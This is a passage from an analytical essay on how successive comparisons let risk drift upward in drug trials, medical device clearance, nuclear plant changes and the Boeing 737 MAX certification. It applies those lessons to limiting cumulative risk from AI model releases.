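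Gladstone and Vach asked how well the margins in 174 real trials protect against losses of this kind. They calculated the chance that a treatment which passes is in fact less effective than the old one. The answer depends heavily on how many inferior treatments enter the trials in the first place:

| Share of tested treatments that are truly less effective | Average share among those that pass |
|---|---|
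| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

They considered the middle case the most interesting. In that case, they reported, a treatment that passed its trial had a 56% chance of being worse (this is the median across trials, so it differs slightly from the table's average). Their conclusion that most margins give too little protection depends on this case. Aberegg and colleagues found near-even results, which fit the first row better, and in that row most treatments that pass are improvements. The last row may be more accurate for reduced treatments.

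Even a well-chosen margin can fail if patients do not stick to their assigned treatment. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If companies tested ten drugs that were each just bad enough to deserve rejection, the chance that at least one got through would be 22% at the intended 2.5% error rate and 61% at a 9% error rate.

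These surveys cover single trials and do not follow a treatment into the next comparison. They can show that in some kinds of trial the new treatment tends to be worse than the old one, but not how often several such declines have followed one another.

### From stents to other devices

Such a series could plausibly occur with heart stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, because manufacturers regularly bring out new versions and test them against older ones. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that in many comparisons of stents or implantable valves, the new device offered patients no clear advantage to make up for possibly worse results, yet the trials allowed relative margins above 1.5. With a margin of 1.5, a new stent could be accepted even if it caused complications in 12% of patients, compared with 8% for the old one.

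Sometimes an expected advantage never appears. Manufacturers designed bioresorbable scaffolds, which dissolve after supporting an artery, to shorten the time patients need blood-thinning drugs and to cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary stents. Several trials found the scaffolds non-inferior for early clots, but the review cites them as an example of promised benefits that may turn out to be absent or even disadvantages. A doctor who had accepted a small loss in exchange for those benefits would have got nothing in return.

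### Clearance by resemblance

Most devices in the United States reach the market with much less evidence than a stent trial provides. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, the manufacturer must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called its predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must raise no new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

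This comparison usually has no numerical margin. An FDA reviewer decides whether a difference in material, shape or power source matters. A chain of drugs usually starts with a placebo trial, but a chain of devices need not start with a tested product. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that a predicate can be a device sold before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA wide powers over devices.

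Outsiders often cannot reconstruct why each step seemed acceptable. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 771 links between 477 meshes, but had to stop wherever the public record did not name a predicate. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research on 1,000 randomly chosen 510(k) devices, only 17.5% of which had any published studies. It also cites a finding that manufacturers' evidence of equivalence was not publicly available, although the law required it to be.

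Metal-on-metal hips are the best-known case of a chain that ended badly. In these artificial joints, a metal ball moves in a metal socket, and the rubbing can release metal particles into the body. Lefkovich and Rothenberg's study of a surgical robot's ancestry, *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, lists these hips and surgical meshes among the failures that earlier researchers have blamed partly on predicate creep. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of one such hip, DePuy's ASR XL. Its distant ancestors included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using years before because too many failed.

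The case shows that a series of equivalence claims can link a new product to one that surgeons abandoned, without anyone asking why they abandoned it. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because researchers chose to study the hip implant after it had failed. A long chain may just as well lead to a good device.

### Do problems pass from one device to the next?

In the medical journal JAMA, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied a larger group of 510(k) devices, all of which had been subject to a Class I recall, the most serious kind, for products that could cause serious injury or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

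The 44% figure would be evidence that recalled predicates are dangerous only if similar devices without a recall had recalled predicates less often. In a more useful comparison of matched devices, a predicate with a Class I recall was 6.4 times as likely as a similar one without such a recall to have a descendant that later had a Class I recall too.

A ratio of 6.4 is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study could not assign predicates at random, and several other causes could have produced the same pattern. Some types of device are harder to make safely than others, and matching may not remove all these differences. A manufacturer with poor quality control may have trouble with both an old product and its successor, even if the two share no faulty part. After one recall, doctors and inspectors may also watch related products more closely and find faults they would otherwise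 have missed.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall a device because of a bad batch, a misleading label or a software error that has nothing to do with the design it took from its predicate. Another device may injure patients for years without a recall because nobody has connected the injuries. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found lower recall rates among products cleared from 2020 to 2023, but notes that problems in these products had had less time to come to light.

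Baseline creep requires risk to rise over successive generations, and a faulty predicate could cause faults in its successors without raising the risk. Suppose a pump fails in 2% of patients, and each of the next five models copies the defect and also fails in 2%. All six models may be recalled, but the risk has not risen. To show creep, researchers would have to count injuries per patient over several generations of a device, with similar patients and similar reporting, and find a higher rate in the later models. Recall studies do not make this comparison. They give good reason to suspect that a chain preserves old problems, but weaker reason to think that it adds new ones.

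### The case for 510(k)

Serious recalls are rare in at least some fields. Of 3,194 plastic surgery devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023, manufacturers recalled 197, or about 6%. Only 11, or about one in 290, had Class I recalls, the most serious kind. Even if a recalled predicate made a Class I recall six times as likely, about 98 in 100 devices with such a predicate would not have one.

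Clearance through 510(k) is also faster and cheaper than the alternatives. The FDA's main route for high-risk devices, premarket approval, requires much more evidence, and the scoping review cites researchers who argue that strict requirements could hold back innovation. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can use the De Novo route, but *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* describes it as fairly slow and expensive too.

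Devices often improve through small changes, whose value is hard to prove in a trial. If a better coating cuts infections from 4.0% to 3.8%, a trial would need roughly 147,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator who insisted on such a trial would in practice keep the worse coating in use. But an increase from 3.8% to 4.0% is just as hard to detect, so a rule that approves small improvements quickly will also approve some changes that make devices slightly worse.

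That trade-off is probably good for a new size of bandage. It is worse for an implant that stays in the body for decades, because the implant's problems may appear only after manufacturers have used it as a predicate for several later models.

### Rules against drift in drug trials

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep successive drug trials from accepting less and less effective drugs, most of which make a new drug's evaluation depend less on the last comparison. Odem-Davis and Fleming recommend comparing each new drug with the best available treatment. They would set the margin by which the new drug may be worse using an estimate of that treatment's effect that allows for uncertainty and likely bias. They would also require the new drug to preserve some of that effect where losing it would matter to patients.

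Another safeguard is to use the original placebo trial when setting later margins. *A victim of its own progress* proposes this for migraine prevention, for which companies have developed several similar drugs that block a signalling molecule called CGRP. If drug C competes with drug B, the margin should depend partly on how B did against a placebo in its own main trials, not only on how it did against drug A. This gives the chain a fixed reference point, but it becomes less useful as patients and medical care change.

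Including a new placebo group deals with that problem directly, because researchers can then measure what the old drug does now. Schumi and Wittes report that the EMA has suggested this wherever possible. Doctors can often justify it for conditions where a placebo does no lasting harm, but not for a disease such as pneumonia, which can kill untreated patients.

Aberegg and colleagues propose calling a treatment superior whenever it is significantly better, whether it is the new one or the old one. They would also require a trial report to justify its margin and state what advantage the new treatment offers. In 11% of the trials they studied, they could neither find a stated advantage nor infer one. More than half of these trials tested cardiovascular stents.

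Stricter rules can make trials much larger. If two antibiotics each cure 80% of patients, a trial with a 10-point margin needs about 340 patients in each group for a 90% chance of success. With a 5-point margin, it needs about 1,340 in each group. Some useful drugs would then never reach patients, because their makers could not afford the trial or because the trial would fail by chance. Everson-Stewart and Emerson similarly say that requiring new drugs to keep more than half of an older drug's effect would reduce bio-creep but also reject more drugs that help.

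### Rules against drift in devices

Manufacturers may name more than one predicate, but the FDA does not allow a "split predicate". A company cannot take the intended use from one device and the technology from another, then claim equivalence to a combination that has never existed. Without this rule, a company could show that a metal is safe in a dental implant and that a plastic hip works well, and use both facts as evidence for a metal hip.

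The ban on split predicates applies to one clearance at a time, so a series of devices can still reach an unfamiliar combination in several steps if the FDA finds each step small enough. The chain that led from a drug-screening kit to a tumour test did not need a split predicate, because each product had its own recent predecessor.

In a September 2023 draft guidance, the FDA recommended choosing predicates that had been cleared with well-established test methods, had performed at least as safely and well as expected, and had no unresolved safety problems from their use or design. It also advised against predicates with a design-related recall. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even in its final form, so a company could still lawfully choose a weaker predicate if that predicate remained legally on the market.

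The advice would help most where someone has already discovered a fault. If manufacturers had followed it, fewer devices would have been based on products with known design problems. It would do less about a series of small losses that never caused a recall. Preferring recent predicates could even make such losses harder to notice, because manufacturers would compare a new device with the latest one in the chain rather than with an older product whose long-term results doctors already know.

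## How can a chain of comparisons be kept from drifting?

The rules for drug trials and medical devices mostly govern which older product a company may compare a new product with and how closely the new one must match it. Nuclear regulators also look at the total risk after each change, and aviation regulators can require a new assessment when an aircraft has changed enough. For AI, researchers have proposed absolute limits and a way to track the combined risk from all models.

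### Keeping the first baseline

A fixed baseline stops margins from compounding. If the city's regulator had kept system A as the reference, it would not have accepted any later system with more than 11 accidents a year. A fixed baseline also stops suppliers from picking the weakest system accepted so far as their reference.

A fixed baseline also helps with harm that a test misses. In the earlier example, each of five successors had a true incident rate 30% higher than the system before it, and all five passed about 3 times in 10. If the evaluator used the same weak test but compared every candidate with the first system, all five would pass only about once in 6,000 tries, because the gap would grow at each step. The first three successors would still all pass about one time in six, and the third has more than twice the first system's incident rate.

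The evaluator needs to be able to test the old baseline. An AI developer can keep an old model and run it on a new test, but a railway that has scrapped its old control system has only the records, which may come from years with less traffic. Trials with people are awkward too, because a company that wants a control group with only 2021 tools has to keep its volunteers away from search engines that now give AI-written answers.

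Comparison with an old baseline can also stop measuring what withholding a new model would achieve. In the made-up example about OpenAI's thresholds, the new model added 30 percentage points over 2021 tools, but withholding it would prevent only 2 of those points for people who can use the rival's model.

A fixed baseline restrains only the developers who accept it. Suppose ten developers each start with one unit of risk, five stay at that level, and the other five double theirs every year. After two years the total is 25 units. It would have been 40 if all ten had doubled, so the five that stayed level have prevented half of the increase. They would prevent less if their customers moved to the other five, or if an attacker needed only one dangerous model.

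### How nuclear regulators limit the total

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets operators make a nuclear power plant slightly more dangerous, for example by testing some valves less often. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes the NRC's method for judging such changes.

The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the reactor's core. Operators calculate it with a model that combines the chances of equipment failures, human errors and events such as fires and earthquakes. The NRC then looks at both the increase and the total:

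| Calculated change in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Clear decrease | The change passes this part of the review |
| Increase below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without a calculation of the total, but wants reductions instead if the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
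| Increase above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A change must also meet a second set of limits, each ten times stricter, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early.

Suppose a reactor has a core damage frequency of 60 in a million, and its operator proposes a series of changes that each add 5 in a million. After eight changes the total reaches 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, and the NRC would not normally consider another increase. If the NRC looked only at the size of each increase, the series could go on forever.

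Very small increases are harder to control because the operator doesn't have to calculate the total risk. About 45 changes that each added 0.9 in a million would take the same reactor past 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore asks operators to track the effects of earlier changes and to report any changes that are not yet in the plant's risk model. If an application comes close to the limits, the operator should discuss the trend in total risk and whether a smaller increase would be practical. The NRC wants evidence that operators do not use their models only to "systematically increase risk".

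The guide is voluntary, and the NRC describes the lines between its regions as "intentionally blurry". An operator can argue that a calculation overstates the risk or leaves out a benefit. The guide also permits a lot of drift below the limit. A reactor that starts at 1 in 100,000 could become almost ten times as dangerous, in modest steps, before it reached 1 in 10,000. To prevent that, the NRC would also need to limit the total change since a fixed date.

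These limits also apply to calculated risk. Nobody can observe an increase of 1 in a million, because it means one extra accident in a million years of operation. The NRC acknowledges that the models cannot yet assess how an organisation's performance affects risk, which was an important part of the danger at NASA. Besides calculating the risk, operators must therefore show that a change does not significantly weaken any layer of protection, such as the containment building or the emergency plan, and must monitor the affected equipment afterwards.

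The limits apply to each reactor, so they do not restrict the number of reactors. A hundred reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, would have one core damage accident per century on average.

The main burden is the risk model, which has to match the plant as it actually runs. AI developers don't have comparable failure data, but they could apply a similar rule to test scores. A developer might allow each model to score up to 2 points higher than the previous one on a test of dangerous abilities, but no more than 6 points higher than the last model it fully assessed. A fourth 2-point increase in a row would then trigger a new full assessment, even though each increase was within the 2-point limit.

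### The 737 MAX and the changed product rule

An airliner design needs a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues in the United States. A new design must meet current safety rules. For a new version of an approved design, the "changed product" rule requires only the changes, and the areas they affect, to meet current rules. The manufacturer can use older rules even for these if the change is not significant, or if meeting current rules would be impractical or add little safety.

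These exceptions make sense because manufacturers would often keep the old brakes if fitting better ones meant certifying the whole aircraft again.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. The aircraft was the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its new features included more efficient engines, structural changes to fit them, and MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

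The FAA then asked for an international review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), by a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that some of the design rules for the MAX dated from 1967, some from Boeing's application in 2012 and others from the years between. Boeing also chose to meet certain later rules.

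JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. But the process did not adequately address the cumulative effects of changes, interactions between systems, or how people respond to them. Boeing had designed MCAS for a high-speed manoeuvre and then adapted it for low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. As Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, JATR found that the documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

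The JATR team recommended that regulators judge every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its crew. The team also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs a redesign or a new certificate. Such reviews could take much more work. A regulator who checks ten changed systems separately has ten reviews to do, but those systems form 45 pairs that might affect each other. The team suggested matching the effort to each change's effect on the aircraft.

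The MAX is good evidence that a regulator can miss dangerous interactions by reviewing changes separately, but weaker evidence that risk rises along a chain of aircraft designs. JATR notes that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, so flying had been very safe while regulators were approving new versions of old designs.

A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes either. JATR also asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to foresee what MCAS could do, and it found that FAA guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures needed updating. Both problems could affect a completely new aircraft. JATR adds that a design can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because the rules cannot cover every situation.

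Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. To carry out part of it, the FAA proposed a rule in 2024, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, that would require manufacturers to give the agency certain safety-critical information about new and changed airliners. The rule would do more to improve communication than to keep risk from building up over successive designs.

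Reform of the changed product rule itself has been slower. Under the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), which took effect in March, a committee had yet to evaluate whether new rules were needed. In June 2026, the FAA published a separate proposal to modernise design standards for airliners and engines. It expects this to make certifying new and changed products cheaper and faster while maintaining or improving safety.

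A full reassessment can catch problems that have built up since the last one, including changes in how people use a system. But someone has to decide when a system has changed enough to need another, and a manufacturer that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to call each change minor.

### An absolute limit beside the comparison

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers move towards shared risk categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards that developers agree in advance. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If safeguards could not bring a model down to an acceptable tier, the developer should not deploy it.

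A fixed risk tier does not change when a rival releases a dangerous model. Suppose the chance of serious harm starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point with each new model, and the tier's limit is 3%. Every new model might pass a comparison with the previous one, but the fifth would exceed the limit. Comparisons would still be useful for choosing between models below the limit.

The main difficulty with an absolute limit is that risk estimates are so uncertain. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers that are larger where measurement is worse or the possible harm is more severe. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and estimates can be wrong by a factor of 3, a developer would need an estimate below 1 in 3,000. A possible error of a factor of 100 would lower that threshold to 1 in 100,000, which many harmless models might fail to meet.

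Where numbers are too unreliable, Caputo and colleagues would base the tiers on detailed scenarios, or on a model's abilities if scenarios don't work either. These tiers would leave more room for judgment, which can also drift.

The EU's Code of Practice also requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it should allow for weaknesses in testing, improvements in a model after its assessment, and users who get around safeguards. They found that AI developers often leave this margin out when they apply their own thresholds.

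An absolute limit can also permit drift below it, as the NRC's does. British nuclear regulation sets two levels to discourage this. The risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such levels, safety engineers commonly require operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A plant at 1 in 50,000 would therefore still have to look for improvements, even though its risk was a fifth of the upper limit.

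Whoever sets the limit can also raise it later. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies under competitive pressure may cut corners. They would like that decision to take AI's benefits into account, but think nobody can yet compare the benefits with the risks well enough.

### Who adds up the risk from all AI models?

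A limit on each model's risk limits the total risk only if someone also tracks how many models there are and how much people use them. For example, fifty independent models would each have to stay at about a 0.002% chance of causing a disaster per year to keep the combined chance at 0.1%.

Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, while most discussion concerns each company's own process. They want assessments standardised enough for governments to combine them and see how much each company adds to the total risk. Companies would test their models, and public bodies such as AI security institutes would supply information companies can't easily get, including what malicious groups can do.

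Developers would also need such a measure to know when to act on the plans for reducing combined risk that *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends.

There did not seem to be an agreed measure in early 2026. That February, Ziosi and colleagues still listed it as an open problem to describe AI risk so that assessments can be compared and show whether risk is building up across the industry. They assigned the problem to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, and standards and intergovernmental bodies. Some developers, including Anthropic, publish estimates of the risk from their own models, but each report covers only one company.

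A body that took on this job could not just add up the companies' figures. In the earlier example of 100 would-be attackers, one unprotected model gave each person a 2% chance of success. If two companies each had such a model and looked only at their own, each would report two expected attacks, for a total of four. But if the same 100 people can use both models, the true figure is two if using both gives them no extra help, or three if it raises each person's chance to 3%. The body would need to know who uses which models, and companies may not want to share that information.

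It would also need the power to act on the total, or a government willing to do so. Suppose the limit is 10 expected attacks a year, existing models account for 9.5, and a new one would add 1. Refusing the new model would protect the companies that released theirs first, even if the newcomer's was safer. Requiring every company to cut its share might be fairer, but it would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The companies would also have a strong reason to influence the body's estimates, a form of capture that Caputo and colleagues warn about.

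### Combining the remedies

The table shows how well each remedy works alone against the causes of drift. Its last row covers the reversed burden of proof used in non-inferiority tests.

| Remedy | Margins that compound | Harm the test misses | Choice of a weak reference | Changed conditions | More systems or more use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on each increase and on the total per system | Yes, at the limit | Partly | Yes | If the risk model is up to date | No |
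| Full assessment after enough change | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Absolute limit per system | Yes, at the limit | Partly, with a buffer | Yes | If evaluators repeat the estimate | No |
| Measuring the total from all systems | Only with a limit | No | Only with a limit | If the data are current | Only with a limit |
| Reversed burden of proof | No | Yes | No | No | No |

For the five successors with hidden 30% increases, the most useful combination is a fixed baseline and a reversed burden of proof. The next table assumes fresh tests of both systems at each step, with about 10 incidents for the reference, and a margin of 30% in the last two rows:

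| Rule | First successor gets in | First three get in | All five get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous system; pass unless the test detects harm | 85% | 56% | 31% |
| Compare with the first system; pass unless the test detects harm | 85% | 17% | 0.02% |
| Compare with the previous system; pass only with evidence that the candidate is less than 30% worse | 5% | about 0.01% | almost never |
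| Compare with the first system; pass only with the same evidence | 5% | almost never | almost never |

Reversing the burden of proof is enough to stop this chain, even with a rolling baseline. But if each successor were only 20% worse than the last, a regulator with plenty of data would correctly find each one within the margin, and after five steps the risk would be about 2.5 times the original. With the first system as a fixed baseline, the second successor would be 44% worse and would almost certainly fail.

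As before, the drawback is the amount of data needed. For an equally safe candidate to have an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would need about 180 incidents for each system, which would take 18 test periods to collect. The regulator could save work by measuring the first system only once, but if that count happened to be too high, every later candidate would pass more easily.

A wider margin would be more practical. Suppose the regulator asks only for evidence that a candidate is less than twice as dangerous as the first system. With about 31 incidents for each system, or three test periods, a candidate as safe as the first system would have an 80% chance of passing. The first successor in the chain would pass about half the time, but the first three would all pass only about once in 600 tries. The regulator would have to keep the first system as the baseline, because if the baseline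 moved, a margin this wide could let the risk double at every step.
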